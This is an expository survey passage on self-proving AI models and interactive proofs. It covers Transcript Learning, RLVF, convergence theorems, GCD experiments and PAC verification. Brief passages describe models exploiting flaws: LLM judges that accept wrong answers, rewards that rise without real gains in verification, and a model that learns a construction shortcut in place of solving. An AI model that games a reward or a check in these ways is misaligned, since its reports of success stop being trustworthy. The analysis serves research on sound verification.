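Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, also separates the two kinds of repetition. Drawing new answers is a form of search, while repeated checks of the same answer make the verifier more reliable, but only if the checks are independent. The verdicts of language models that serve as judges usually are not. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, were accepted by at least six of eight such judges. A majority vote of judges lowered the best achievable share of right answers among those accepted on MATH-500,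 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

Repetition also makes true claims harder to prove when the prover is imperfect. An honest prover passes every run, but a model with a 98% chance of passing each run has only a 67% chance of passing all 20 independent runs.

The number of runs also grows quickly when s is close to 1. Zhang and colleagues describe an organizer who checks a conference schedule for conflicts by testing requirements drawn at random from a complete list. If one of 100 requirements fails, each draw misses it 99% of the time. Reducing the chance of missing it to 1% takes 459 draws, so the organizer would do better to check all 100 requirements once.

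### Near misses and several right answers

So far, each question has had one right answer, and all other answers have been equally wrong. Amit and colleagues also give a more general definition. It uses a loss ℓ(x, y) between 0 and 1, which measures how far the output y is from being right, and a threshold λ for the loss that the user can tolerate. The two conditions on the verifier become:

- Completeness: if ℓ(x, y) = 0, the honest prover gets V to accept with probability 1.
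- Soundness: if ℓ(x, y) > λ, no prover gets V to accept with probability above s.

The definition of Verifiability stays the same. The model's loss is at most λ with probability at least β − s, by the same argument as before.

One of their examples is counting the primes up to a number x below one billion, where the loss is the size of the error divided by a billion. There are 168 primes up to 1,000. If the user can tolerate an error of 5, the verifier must accept 168 from an honest prover and reject 174 with probability at least 1 − s. It may accept or reject 170, which is wrong but within the tolerance. If the verifier accepts only exact answers, a model whose answers are always off by two could therefore satisfy the user every time and still have a Verifiability of zero.

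The general definition also covers questions with several right answers, each of which has a loss of 0. Some questions have no right answer, such as asking Mathematica for an x that equals both 1 and 2. The verifier must then reject every output with high probability, so even a perfect model fails on these questions. To avoid this, the ground truth can include "no solution" as a right answer, but the model then has to prove that no solution exists.

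For long outputs, the loss can be the fraction of symbols that must change to make the output correct. With λ = 1%, the verifier must reject a 1,000-symbol output that needs more than 10 changes. This special case is an interactive proof of proximity. Researchers introduced such proofs to let a verifier read only part of its input, while Amit and colleagues want to allow for the small errors that machine learning users often accept.

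### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee does not cover answers that the model fails to prove. In one of the experiments by Amit and colleagues, a small model gave the right GCD 98.8% of the time but proved only 60.3% of its answers. Since s = 0, the verifier rejected every wrong answer, but about 97% of the answers it rejected were right. A user who discards the rejected answers loses many right ones, but keeping them means relying on average accuracy again.

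Verifiability also does not show which inputs the model can handle. The experiment drew each number from 1 to 10,000, with lengths of one, two, three and four digits about equally likely, so both numbers had four digits in only about one pair in 16. A model that failed on all those pairs could still have a Verifiability of nearly 94%, but it would be useless to someone who works only with four-digit numbers.

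A shift in the inputs does not affect soundness, so this user would see rejections but no false proofs. When s is above zero, though, the chance that an accepted answer is wrong depends on α and β for the user's own inputs. A model that is right on 99% of its test inputs may be right on only 1% of unusual ones, and even with s = 1%, half of its accepted answers on those unusual inputs could be wrong.

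Soundness also depends on whether the ground truth captures what the user wants. In the conference example, a schedule has no conflicts if it matches the recorded availability of speakers and rooms and no overlapping sessions share a speaker or room. Back-to-back sessions are allowed, so a speaker could have to finish in one building at 10:30 and start in another at the same moment. A proof that this schedule has no conflicts would be valid even though the schedule would not work.

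The verifier's code can contain a mistake even when the ground truth is right. In *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013) examined checkers from LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms. One was supposed to check matchings, which are sets of a graph's edges that share no vertices. The checker fits on one page, but it did not test whether the proposed edges belonged to the graph. Alkassar and colleagues used computer-checked proofs to show that their versions of such checkers accept exactly the valid certificates. They did not have to verify the matching algorithm, whose description and code take up 15 pages.

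## How can a model be trained to convince a fixed verifier?

A sound verifier is useful only if some model can satisfy it. Amit and colleagues propose two ways to train such a model. Transcript Learning (TL) trains the model to imitate conversations that the verifier accepted. Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback (RLVF) has the model attempt its own proofs and trains it on the ones that succeed.

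Both methods train models that write one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text such as a word, a digit or a sign. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters θ, a long list of numbers that training adjusts.

### Why the verdict cannot be differentiated

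Neural networks usually learn by following a gradient, which shows how fast an objective rises or falls as each parameter changes. The verifier's verdict has no useful gradient because both the model's tokens and the verdict are discrete. A tiny change in the parameters θ usually leaves the drawn tokens unchanged, so the verdict stays the same. When a token does change, the verdict may flip. For example, given the inputs 212 and 159 and the answer 53, the GCD verifier accepts the coefficients 1 and −1 but rejects 1 and 1, which differ only in the sign of the second coefficient.

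Verifiability, β, is the total probability of all the transcripts that the verifier accepts, and it varies smoothly with θ. There are far too many of these transcripts to add up their probabilities, so both methods estimate the gradient from samples.

The estimates rest on a short calculation. The probability P that the model gives a particular series of answers is the product p₁p₂…pₙ of its probabilities for the individual tokens. For any positive quantity P, calculus gives ∇P = P ∇log P, where ∇ stands for the gradient. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so

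∇P = P × (∇log p₁ + ∇log p₂ + … + ∇log pₙ).

Standard software for neural networks computes every term on the right.

Amit and colleagues took their general approach from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's outputs. Human judgments are expensive, whereas a training program can run a verifier millions of times. But the verifier returns only a single bit at the end of the conversation, so it gives the model no guidance in the earlier rounds.

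### Transcript Learning

TL needs a supply of accepted transcripts, for example from an honest prover that the developer can run. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw an input x from the distribution μ, and obtain a transcript in which the honest prover convinces the verifier of the right output.
2. For each token the prover sent, compute the probability pᵢ that the model would have produced it, given everything before it. Skip the verifier's questions, because the model never has to write them.
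3. Compute the gradient of each log pᵢ.
4. Change the parameters by η × (p₁p₂…pₙ) × (the sum of these gradients), where η is a small step size.

In the GCD experiments, numbers are written in base 210, so 53 is a single digit. The prover's part of the transcript for 212 and 159 has nine tokens, because 53, 1 and −1 each need a sign, a digit and an end marker. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.9, the product of the nine probabilities is about 0.39.

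The analysis uses an agreement function:

A(θ) = Pr[the model's answers match the honest prover's, token for token].

The probability is over random inputs and transcripts, and both provers receive the same questions. Whenever their answers match, the verifier accepts, because it accepted the same conversation with the honest prover. A(θ) is therefore a lower bound on Verifiability. The bound can be loose. For example, a model that always proves 53 with coefficients 4 and −5 always convinces the verifier but never matches a transcript that uses 1 and −1.

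By the gradient lemma, the average direction of TL's steps is exactly ∇A(θ). For one input and one transcript, the probability of a match is P = p₁p₂…pₙ, and step 4 moves along ∇P by the formula above. Averaging over inputs and transcripts turns P into A(θ) and ∇P into ∇A(θ).

A developer who can run an honest prover may still want to train a model, because Zhao and Kang (2026), in *Self-proving LLM (contd.)*, their notes on a lecture by Paradise, argue that the model may take less compute to run. An honest prover has to handle every input, including the hardest, while the model only has to handle those that are likely under μ. The developer only has to collect the transcripts and train the model once.

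### Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback

RLVF needs neither an honest prover nor an answer key. Each step uses the model's own attempt:

1. Draw an input x, and let the model produce an output y.
2. Run the verifier, with the model answering its questions.
3. If the verifier rejects, leave the parameters alone. If it accepts, add up the gradients of log pᵢ over all the tokens the model produced, and change the parameters by η times this sum.

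According to the gradient lemma for RLVF, the average direction of these steps is the gradient of Verifiability itself, not of a lower bound. Verifiability, β, is the sum of the probabilities of all accepted transcripts. Each probability is the model's part, P, times the probability of the verifier's questions, which does not depend on θ. Differentiating β therefore multiplies each accepted transcript's probability by its sum of log-gradients. The gradient is thus the average of this sum of log-gradients over the transcripts the model generates, with rejected ones counting as zero.

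The RLVF step omits the product p₁p₂…pₙ because the model already generates likely transcripts more often. A TL step equals the average RLVF step for an imaginary verifier that accepts only the honest prover's answers. The real verifier accepts any valid proof, so RLVF rewards the coefficients 4 and −5 as much as 1 and −1.

As Amit and colleagues note, RLVF is the policy gradient method, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward of 1 when the verifier accepts and 0 when it rejects. It also rewards wrong answers that the verifier accepts, but the bound α ≥ β − s still holds after any amount of training.

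### The problem of the first success

If the verifier rejects every attempt, RLVF does not change the model. Amit and colleagues used batches of 2,048 inputs. A model with 48% Verifiability gets about 980 acceptances per batch, but at 0.01%, about four batches in five contain none. Even the exact gradient can be tiny. If Verifiability is a sigmoid function of one parameter, β = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the gradient is β(1 − β), which is 250 times smaller at β = 0.1% than at β = 50%.

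Amit and colleagues therefore suggest training a model with TL until it sometimes succeeds, then improving it with RLVF. Zhao and Kang describe this order as common practice, and say that practitioners make little use of honest provers because running them takes a lot of computation.

Another remedy is partial credit. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose software checks proofs that a program meets its specification. The model wrote eight programs per task, and training compared their rewards with one another. With an all-or-nothing reward and a success rate of 1%, all eight programs would fail 92% of the time, leaving no difference in reward to learn from. The reward therefore gave some credit to programs that compiled but did not pass verification. The average reward rose quickly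 over an estimated 199,662 calls to the verifier, but according to the paper, this does not by itself show that the model got better at verification. With partial credit, training follows the gradient of the average reward, which can rise while Verifiability stays the same.

### How many transcripts are enough?

Amit and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for TL, which makes four assumptions:

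- A is a concave function of θ, meaning that its graph never dips below a straight line between two of its points. Such a function has no false peaks where training could get stuck.
- Some parameter setting θ*, at a distance of less than B from zero, has A(θ*) ≥ 1 − ε/2.
- The gradient of a token's log-probability has length at most L, for every token, text and parameter setting.
- The prover sends at most C tokens in any conversation.

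TL starts from θ = 0, takes m steps with one transcript each and a step size of B/(CL√m), and outputs the average of the parameters along the way. The theorem states that the expected Verifiability of the resulting model is at least 1 − ε if

m ≥ 4C²B²L²/ε².

The proof uses a standard result about gradient ascent. On a concave function, m noisy steps whose directions have length at most G bring the expected value to within BG/√m of the value at θ*. In TL, each step's direction is a product of probabilities, which is at most 1, times a sum of at most C gradients, each of length at most L, so G = CL. Setting BCL/√m equal to ε/2 gives the formula. The other ε/2 allows for θ* being imperfect.

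With C = 10, B = 10, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 4 million transcripts. Halving ε to 0.05 raises this to 16 million, and halving C to 5 instead lowers it to 1 million. Amit and colleagues conclude that proof systems with less communication make learning more efficient. Halving ε may more than quadruple the number of transcripts, though, because a model that predicts each token with more certainty often needs larger parameters, and hence a larger B.

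The guarantee applies to the average over training runs. If ε = 1%, the average shortfall is at most 1%. A single run could fall short by more, but the bound on the average means there is at least a 90% chance that the run's shortfall is below 10%.

### Does the theorem apply to neural networks?

Amit and colleagues acknowledge that concavity does not hold in general for deep networks, and present the assumption as a simplification common in learning theory. It fails even for a model with one parameter θ that produces the right token with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), because this probability curves upward for negative θ.

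If the probability A were concave for all θ, it would have to be constant, and training could not improve it. This is because a non-constant concave function defined for all θ falls without limit in some direction, while a probability cannot fall below zero. A non-constant A can therefore be concave only on a limited region, such as the parameters within distance B of zero. Training would then have to stay inside that region, for instance by moving θ back to the edge whenever a step leaves it. This common modification does not change the bound on m.

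Even on such a region, concavity makes the bound very large if the model's starting agreement, A₀, is small. A concave function lies below its tangent, so to get from A₀ to 1 − ε/2 within distance B, the starting gradient must have length at least (1 − ε/2 − A₀)/B. But TL's gradient has length at most A₀CL, because each transcript's contribution is multiplied by its probability. So CBL must be at least about 1/A₀, and the theorem's m must be at least about 4/(A₀ε)².

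A₀ is tiny for long proofs. A model that gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.9 reproduces the whole transcript with probability 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. With ε = 0.1, the theorem then requires around 500 billion transcripts, even though the model predicts each token quite well. TL as analyzed therefore has a version of the difficulty that RLVF has in getting its first success.

An informal version of the theorem assumes only that some θ* has high Verifiability, but the formal version and its proof require high agreement with the transcripts, which may be impossible. Suppose that for every input the transcripts show one of two valid proofs, each half the time, such as the coefficients (1, −1) or (−2, 3) for 212 and 159. If the model gives these proofs probabilities u and v, its agreement on that input is u/2 + v/2, which is at most 1/2 because u + v ≤ 1. The model may still convince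 the verifier every time. If a proof has ten steps, each chosen independently from two equally likely alternatives, agreement is at most 1/1,024.

A developer can avoid this by using an honest prover that always gives the same proof for the same input and questions. Every interactive proof has such a prover, because one can fix the prover's best choices in advance, but this prover may be hard to run. A collection of proofs by different people would not meet this condition.

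### Did the experiments use the analyzed algorithm?

Ordinary language-model training follows the gradient of log P, which is the sum in step 4 of TL without the weight p₁p₂…pₙ. For a single transcript, this update and TL's point in the same direction. Over many transcripts they differ, because TL gives very little weight to transcripts to which the model assigns low probability, and the model has the most to learn from these.

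The paper does not state whether its experiments used the weight, and its appendix mentions a loss without giving a formula. Paradise's published code adapts nanoGPT, a small training program by Andrej Karpathy whose standard loss has no such weight. The arithmetic also suggests that the experiments left it out. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over about 210 tokens gives a particular nine-token proof a probability of about 10^(−21). Steps scaled down by that much would be lost in rounding, yet the models learned from scratch. The experiments also used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's steps, instead of the plain steps in the theorem.

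Training without the weight gives a guarantee of its own. Let J be the average of −log P over fresh inputs and transcripts, which is the usual loss added up over the prover's tokens. Because the exponential function curves upward, the average of P is at least e^(−J). Hence

β ≥ A ≥ e^(−J),

and a loss of 0.05 per transcript implies a Verifiability of at least 95%. For the one-parameter model with the sigmoid function, log P is concave everywhere, although P is not. This does not make deep networks concave, but a developer can measure J after training without knowing whether any convergence theorem applies.

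### Where do the transcripts come from?

With a doubly efficient proof system, a developer can run both the honest prover and the verifier and record as many conversations as training requires. The GCD proof is a simple case, since the extended Euclidean algorithm produces the coefficients along with the answer.

Without such a prover, a developer can sometimes choose a solution first and then build a problem that it solves. For example, shuffling the labels of a graph gives a second graph isomorphic to the first, and the shuffle is the proof. To build a satisfiable logical formula, the developer can choose values for the variables, generate random conditions, and keep only those that the values satisfy.

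Problems made this way may differ from those that users ask. Suppose each condition in the formula states a value for each of three variables and requires at least one variable to have its stated value. The hidden solution violates one of the eight possible combinations of stated values, so the formula can only use the other seven. Across those seven, a given variable's stated value matches the hidden solution four times and differs three times, so the value stated more often is likely to be the hidden one. For a variable that appears in 35 conditions, this holds about 80% of the time. A model could learn to count stated values instead of solving formulas, and counting would fail on formulas that weren't built around a solution.

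Amit and colleagues warn that models may learn such patterns of the construction process, and recommend using varied generators and testing on inputs from other sources. As with any other shift in the inputs, Verifiability may drop, but soundness still holds.

Backward generation can also fail to help even when it introduces no bias. In the discrete logarithm problem, the input is a number h, and the task is to find the exponent z for which g^z = h, where g is a fixed number and the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime. Checking z is easy. Choosing z uniformly at random and computing h gives a uniformly random power of g, so the training inputs have the same distribution as the test inputs. But much of cryptography rests on the belief that no efficient algorithm can find z. If that belief is right, no efficient training on any number of these transcripts can produce an efficient model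 with more than negligible Verifiability. A convergence theorem for TL therefore has to assume something about how learnable the proofs are, as well as that transcripts exist.

### Annotated transcripts

Designers of proof systems keep the honest prover's messages as short as possible. But a short proof may be hard to write directly because it omits the steps needed to find it. Amit and colleagues therefore add intermediate work to the transcripts during training, much as a language model can write out its reasoning before answering.

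An annotation system has two parts, an annotator and an extractor. The annotator inserts the intermediate work into the training transcripts, and may use about as much computation as the honest prover. The extractor is a trivial program that removes this work before a message goes to the verifier. In proofs with several rounds, the model's input still includes its own annotated answers.

For the inputs 46 and 39, Euclid's algorithm divides repeatedly and produces the remainders 7, 4, 3 and 1. The extended version also tracks the multiple of 46 used to form each remainder, which gives 1, −5, 6 and −11. The first coefficient is the last of these, −11, and the second coefficient is 13, since −11 × 46 + 13 × 39 = 1. The annotation is the first T rows of this calculation, where the cutoff T keeps the text short. The model writes these rows and then the coefficients, and the verifier sees only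 the coefficients.

Annotations do not affect soundness, because the verifier runs the same check on the same kind of message. They make the text longer, which worsens the bound on m if C counts every token the model has to learn. Even so, annotations raised Verifiability in the GCD experiments more than anything else the researchers tried. The theorem accounts for the number of tokens but not directly for how easily each one follows from those before it.

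### Later theory on learning to prove

The original paper leaves the convergence of RLVF open, since convergence bounds for policy gradient methods are a difficult research area. In March 2026, Paradise listed bounds on the number of samples RLVF needs as future work with Nicolas Flammarion. Paradise also asked whether some quantity like the VC dimension determines how many samples it takes to learn a self-proving model for a given problem and proof system. So far, each verifier needs its own training, and it is an open question whether a single model can learn to convince every verifier in some class if its input includes the verifier's code.

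Theorists have also studied reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards more generally. *Verification with Transfer* (2026) lists work on coverage (how much probability the starting model gives to good answers), automatic selection of training problems, and the limits of learning from final outcomes alone.

*Verify to Amplify* (2026) compares imitation with interaction when the verifier itself has to be learned. To reach similar soundness and completeness, a learner that only sees transcripts from a perfect verifier may need more examples than an interactive learner, by a factor proportional to the VC dimension of the class of possible verifiers. This bound does not carry over directly to TL, where the learner has the verifier's code.

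The form of the transcripts can matter as much as their number. *Exponential Sample Complexity Separation between Flat and Hierarchical Agentic Theorem Provers* (2026) studies models that learn from proofs that reuse intermediate results. A flat transcript repeats a result's proof at each use, while a hierarchical one includes the proof once and refers back to it. If each of 20 levels uses the result below it twice, the flat version contains over a million copies of the lowest result's proof. The paper shows that the number of samples sufficient for its guarantee can be exponentially larger for flat transcripts. It does not prove that learning from flat transcripts requires that many samples.

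Self-play offers a way around the problem of the first success, by giving the prover new problems that are only slightly harder than those it can already solve. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, analyze a system with two parts, a prover and a conjecturer that proposes new theorems. They treat theorems as points in a graph. A link between two theorems means that, for every prover the developer might train, the success rates on the two differ by at most p/2, where p is a fixed target. The system starts with easy theorems whose proofs it has, and repeats these steps:

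1. Train the prover until it succeeds with probability at least p on all but a fraction ε of the current theorems.
2. Pick a random current theorem and move to a random neighbor.
3. If the prover's success rate on the neighbor is at least p/2, sample proofs until the verifier accepts one, and add the neighbor to the next training set. Otherwise discard it.

The rule for links ensures that a neighbor of a theorem the prover has mastered always passes the test in step 3. With p = 50%, the verifier accepts a proof after at most four tries on average.

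Their main theorem assumes that the graph is infinite and well connected. For some constant κ and any finite set of theorems, the number of links leading out of the set must be at least 1/κ times the total number of links at its members, with links inside the set counting twice. If ε is below 1/(2κ²), the number of theorems the prover has mastered after t rounds is, with high probability, at least a constant times

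((1 − ε)/(1 − 1/(2κ²)))^(2t).

An infinite tree in which every theorem has four neighbors satisfies the condition with κ = 2. With ε = 5%, the guaranteed number then grows by about 18% per round, or about 3,700-fold in 50 rounds.

The theorem does not explain how the prover learns. It assumes that a certain number of samples is enough for step 1, which Chen and Li justify by general learning theory. The rule for links is also demanding, because ordinary learning theory does not cover success on theorems outside the training distribution.

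Chen and Li illustrate the rule with discrete logarithms. The problems with exponents z and z + 1 are neighbors, because multiplying or dividing by g turns one into the other. These problems form a ring, and any unbroken stretch of it, however long, has at most two links to problems outside it. The ring is also finite, so the theorem does not guarantee exponential growth. This is consistent with the belief that discrete logarithms are hard.

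A large set of theorems may also be mostly uninteresting, such as ever more complicated arithmetic. Chen and Li report that designers of existing self-play systems have met this problem, and that one system, STP, filters out inelegant conjectures. They propose counting all the theorems within a few links of those the prover has mastered, so that a tight cluster of similar theorems scores lower than the same number spread widely. Their improved conjecturer chooses among neighboring theorems to try to raise this count.

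## How well did a small transformer learn to prove its arithmetic?

The convergence theorem for TL relies on assumptions that neural networks do not meet, so experiments are needed to find out whether a real network can learn to prove its answers. Amit and colleagues tested this by training a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on greatest common divisors (GCDs). Their verifier accepts an answer only if it comes with valid Bézout coefficients, and it never accepts a wrong answer.

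### The setup

François Charton had studied how transformers learn to output GCDs, without proofs, in *Can transformers learn the greatest common divisor?* (2024). Amit and colleagues scaled Charton's setup down to fit on a single GPU and added proofs. They trained a GPT with eight layers and 6.3 million parameters, starting from random parameters and using only GCD problems.

Each input is a pair of whole numbers from 1 to 10,000, drawn log-uniformly, so a number is about as likely to lie between 10 and 100 as between 1,000 and 10,000. The model reads and writes numbers in base 210, where each input number has at most two digits. For example, 212 is written as the digits 1 and 2, since 212 = 1 × 210 + 2. The model generates tokens in order, with the GCD before the coefficients, so its answer is fixed before it starts the proof.

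The main training runs took 100,000 steps of 1,024 transcripts each, or about ten passes over a dataset of about 10 million transcripts. The researchers then tested each model on 1,000 held-out pairs. With a test this size, chance alone can move a measured rate of 60% by about three percentage points either way.

### Answering and proving

The table gives the results. Its last column is the share of all test pairs for which the model found the right GCD but failed to prove it.

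| Training | Right answers | Verifiability | Right but unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | No proofs | – |
| TL | 98.8% | 60.3% | 38.5% |
| TL, then RLVF | About 99% | 78.3% | About 21% |
| TL with annotated transcripts | 98.6% | 96.0% | 2.6% |

All four models answer almost equally well, but their ability to prove those answers varies widely. The model trained with plain TL is very slightly more accurate than the annotated model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to choose the annotated one.

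One reason is that the coefficients are much less predictable than the GCD. About two-thirds of the pairs in this distribution have a GCD of 1, but the coefficients vary even when the GCD does not. For example, 46 has a GCD of 1 with each of 35, 37 and 39, but Euclid's algorithm produces the coefficients 16 and −21 for the first pair, −4 and 5 for the second, and −11 and 13 for the third. A small change in the input can change both the size and the sign of the right coefficients, and the verifier rejects coefficients that are only approximately right.

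Learning to prove may have slightly reduced the model's accuracy. The model trained only on answers made about 2 mistakes per 1,000 pairs, compared with 12 for plain TL and 14 for annotated transcripts. The model writes annotations after its answer, so they could not have helped it find the GCD, only prove that it was right. With annotations, the model proved about 97% of its right answers, compared with 61% for plain TL.

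An early version of the paper, from 2024, reported a Verifiability of 96.7% for the annotated model, and Paradise still used that figure in March 2026. The difference from 96.0% is well within sampling error.

### A month of reinforcement learning

The figures for RLVF are less consistent. In the paper by Amit and colleagues, the final model's Verifiability is 78.3% in the results table but 79.3% in the text. The starting model's Verifiability is 40% in the text but 48% in the caption of the learning curve. Sampling error could explain the first discrepancy but probably not the second. Depending on which figures are right, RLVF raised Verifiability by 30 to 39 percentage points.

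With either starting point, the initial model was weaker than the one that reached 60.3% with TL alone, so the increase from 60.3% to 78.3% in the table is not the gain from applying RLVF to that model.

Even the smaller gain is substantial, since the model learned only from the verifier's verdicts, with no further honest transcripts. But the run took four million iterations, or one month and four days on one GPU. With 2,048 inputs per iteration, the model made about 8 billion attempts, about 80 times the number of transcripts the TL models were trained on. A TL run with annotations took about 75 minutes and reached a higher Verifiability.

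This comparison favors TL because the GCD has a fast honest prover that can supply any number of annotated transcripts. For a problem without such a prover, RLVF might be the only one of the two methods available. The researchers ran RLVF only once, so the result may depend on random choices in training. They also started that run from a model trained with plain TL, so the experiment doesn't show how much RLVF would improve a model that writes out intermediate steps.

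### Did the model only copy Euclid's steps?

The annotations may have helped because the model learned to carry out Euclid's algorithm by writing out each step. If so, it would be unable to prove answers that needed more steps than it had room to write. Amit and colleagues tested this explanation by varying the cutoff T, the number of steps included in each training transcript.

They define the Euclidean depth of a pair as the number of steps that Euclid's algorithm takes before it stops. For 46 and 39, the depth is five:

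| Step | Current number | Multiple of 46 used to form it | Quotient by the next number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 39 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | −5 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

From step 3 on, each entry in the second and third columns is the entry two rows up minus the product of the quotient two rows up and the entry one row up. For example, 7 = 46 − 1 × 39. After step 5, the current number is 4 − 1 × 3 = 1, which is the GCD, and the multiple of 46 is −5 − 1 × 6 = −11, which is the first coefficient. The second coefficient, 13, follows from the first.

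With a cutoff of T = 3, the transcript contains only the first three rows and then jumps to −11 and 13. A model that had learned only to fill in the rows would fail here, because it would have to work out the last two rows without writing them down. For pairs with a depth below the cutoff, the researchers filled the remaining space by repeating the last step, which contains the final coefficients, so the model can copy its proof from the annotation.

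A model limited to the written steps could therefore prove its answer only for pairs with a depth of at most T. From 100,000 random draws, Amit and colleagues estimated that 47% of pairs have a depth of at most 3, 63% at most 4 and 75% at most 5. They trained models without annotations and models with cutoffs from 3 to 7, three times each from different random starts. Verifiability rose with the cutoff, and at every cutoff it exceeded the limit for a model that uses only the written steps.

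This rules out the simple explanation, but the limit is easy to exceed when annotations are short. The model trained with plain TL proved 60.3% of its answers without writing any steps, more than the 47% limit for T = 3. A network can evidently find many coefficients in some other way, but the experiment does not identify how.

The transformer may do several of Euclid's steps internally, or it may partly rely on coefficients memorized in training. Small numbers are so common in this distribution that the pair 46 and 39 would appear about 65 times in 10 million random draws. About three-quarters of newly drawn pairs would already be among those 10 million. Unless the researchers removed these duplicates, many test pairs also occurred in training. If they did remove them, the test pairs had larger numbers on average than the training pairs, and the measured Verifiability would probably understate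 the true value for the original distribution.

### Does the number base matter?

The choice of base 210 follows Charton's finding that transformers most easily learn to recognize GCDs that are products of the base's prime factors. Since 210 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7, the last digit of a number in base 210 shows whether each of these four primes divides it, while in decimal it shows this only for 2 and 5. A model can therefore tell which of the four primes two inputs share from their last digits alone. This doesn't help it find the GCD of 212 and 159, which is the prime number 53.

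Amit and colleagues checked whether the base has a similar effect on proofs. They trained 68 models with plain TL, each in a different base between 2 and 1,386, with 17 bases for each number of distinct prime factors from one to four. Verifiability was higher in bases with more prime factors, but only by a few percentage points. The researchers suggest the difference was small because these models trained on a tenth as much data as the others.

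They call the effect statistically significant because the error bars of the four groups do not overlap. But each bar extends only one standard error from the average, and two such bars can be separate when the averages differ by only about 1.4 times the standard error of their difference. The usual threshold for significance is about 2 times. A consistent rise across four groups is still better evidence than any single comparison.

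The groups also differ in how many digits their inputs need. The smallest number with four distinct prime factors is 210, so every input fits in two digits in that group's bases. Bases with a single prime factor can be much smaller, and in base 2 an input can take 14 digits. Shorter transcripts could therefore explain some of the effect. In any case, the few points from the choice of base are minor compared with the 36 points that annotations added to Verifiability.

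### What the task could not test

A GCD proof is a single message with no questions from the verifier, so the experiment did not test whether a model can learn to answer questions it cannot predict. In the protocol for graph non-isomorphism, for example, the prover has to respond to a newly shuffled graph in every round. A model could imitate certificates well and still fail at this. The GCD verifier also has zero soundness error, so the experiment did not test how a trained model behaves with a verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers.

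Euclid's algorithm computes the GCD quickly and exactly, so the trained model has no practical advantage. The algorithm needs at most 18 divisions for numbers below 10,000, while the model performs roughly 6 million multiplications for each token, and even a proof without annotations has several tokens. Zhao and Kang argue that a model may be worth training because it can take less computation to run than an honest prover, but this one takes more.

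The inputs are also small. There are only 100 million ordered pairs of numbers up to 10,000, and a table of their coefficients would take up less than half a gigabyte. Over the 8 billion attempts in the RLVF run, even the rarest pair would come up about once on average. The experiments do not include larger numbers, where a model could rely less on memory and would need more of Euclid's steps.

In 2024, Amit and colleagues described scaling up the experiments as the next step toward practical use and noted that interactive proofs exist for far harder problems than the GCD. Their 2025 NeurIPS version added the RLVF run but kept the same task. Since then, nobody appears to have published an independent replication, or a larger experiment that trains a model against a verifier with a proven soundness error and measures the model's Verifiability in the same way.

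In a March 2026 lecture, Paradise listed practical self-proving models for sound verifiers as future work, including a project with Thomas Bourgeat on specialized languages based on the proof checker Lean. Other researchers have trained much larger language models with feedback from automatic checks, but Paradise said the verifiers used there have "rarely been provably sound". A high score from a verifier without proven soundness does not give the lower bound on correctness that Verifiability provides.

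Repeating most of the original study would take little compute. All the TL runs together took about 40 hours on one GPU, not counting the search for good training settings, and Amit and colleagues have released their code, data and models.

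## How can someone with little data check that a learned model is close to the best available?

A self-proving model proves each answer separately, while PAC verification concerns the model as a whole. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser and colleagues defined it as a task in which a prover who has learned a predictor from a lot of data must convince a verifier with much less data that the predictor is close to the best available.

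### The definition

Both parties know the hypothesis class H but not the distribution D of labeled examples. Each has its own access to D. In the simplest version, both draw random examples independently, while in others the prover has stronger access, such as membership queries. The parties exchange messages, and the verifier then either outputs a predictor h or rejects.

H is PAC verifiable if there are a verifier and an honest prover that meet two conditions for every distribution D and all positive ε and δ:

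- Completeness: with the honest prover, the verifier outputs a predictor h with L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.
- Soundness: with any prover, the verifier outputs a predictor h with L(h) > L(H) + ε with probability at most δ.

The protocol must be doubly efficient, in both data and running time. A dishonest prover may have unlimited computing power and may even know D exactly, but it must not see the verifier's examples before it sends its predictor. Otherwise, it could send one that is right on those examples and wrong everywhere else.

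The verifier may accept a good predictor from a prover that breaks the rules, because soundness does not require the verifier to catch every lie.

A verifier could meet both conditions by ignoring the prover and learning a predictor from its own data. A protocol is therefore useful only if the verifier needs fewer examples than a learner, or a kind of data access that is easier to obtain. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker guarantee, L(h) ≤ αL(H) + ε for some α > 1, and their main protocol for saving examples has α = 2.

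### When the verifier knows the benchmark

In the realizable case, L(H) = 0, so the verifier only has to measure the loss of the predictor it receives. In Goldwasser and colleagues' protocol, it accepts if the predictor gets at most a fraction 0.9ε of the examples wrong. On the order of 1/ε² examples are enough to estimate the loss to within 0.1ε with probability 9/10. The verifier is then likely to accept a predictor whose loss is at most 0.8ε and to reject one whose loss is above ε.

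Learning takes at least on the order of d/ε examples in this case. Since d can be arbitrarily large, so can the number of examples the verifier saves.

If the honest prover's predictor never makes a mistake, the verifier can require a perfect score and use fewer examples. With ε = 5%, a predictor whose loss is above 5% gets all 45 random examples right with probability less than 0.95^45, which is just under 10%.

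The verifier can do this because it knows the benchmark in advance. Mutreja and Shafer (2026) give a similar example about graphs in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. Suppose the verifier knows that the smallest cover of a graph has k vertices, but can only see random edges. The prover proposes k vertices, and the verifier checks that they cover all the edges in its sample. If they miss more than 5% of the graph's edges, a sample of 45 random edges will include a missed edge with probability above 90%, however large the graph is. Without a prover, finding such a set can take a number of random edges proportional to the number of vertices.

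### When the benchmark is unknown

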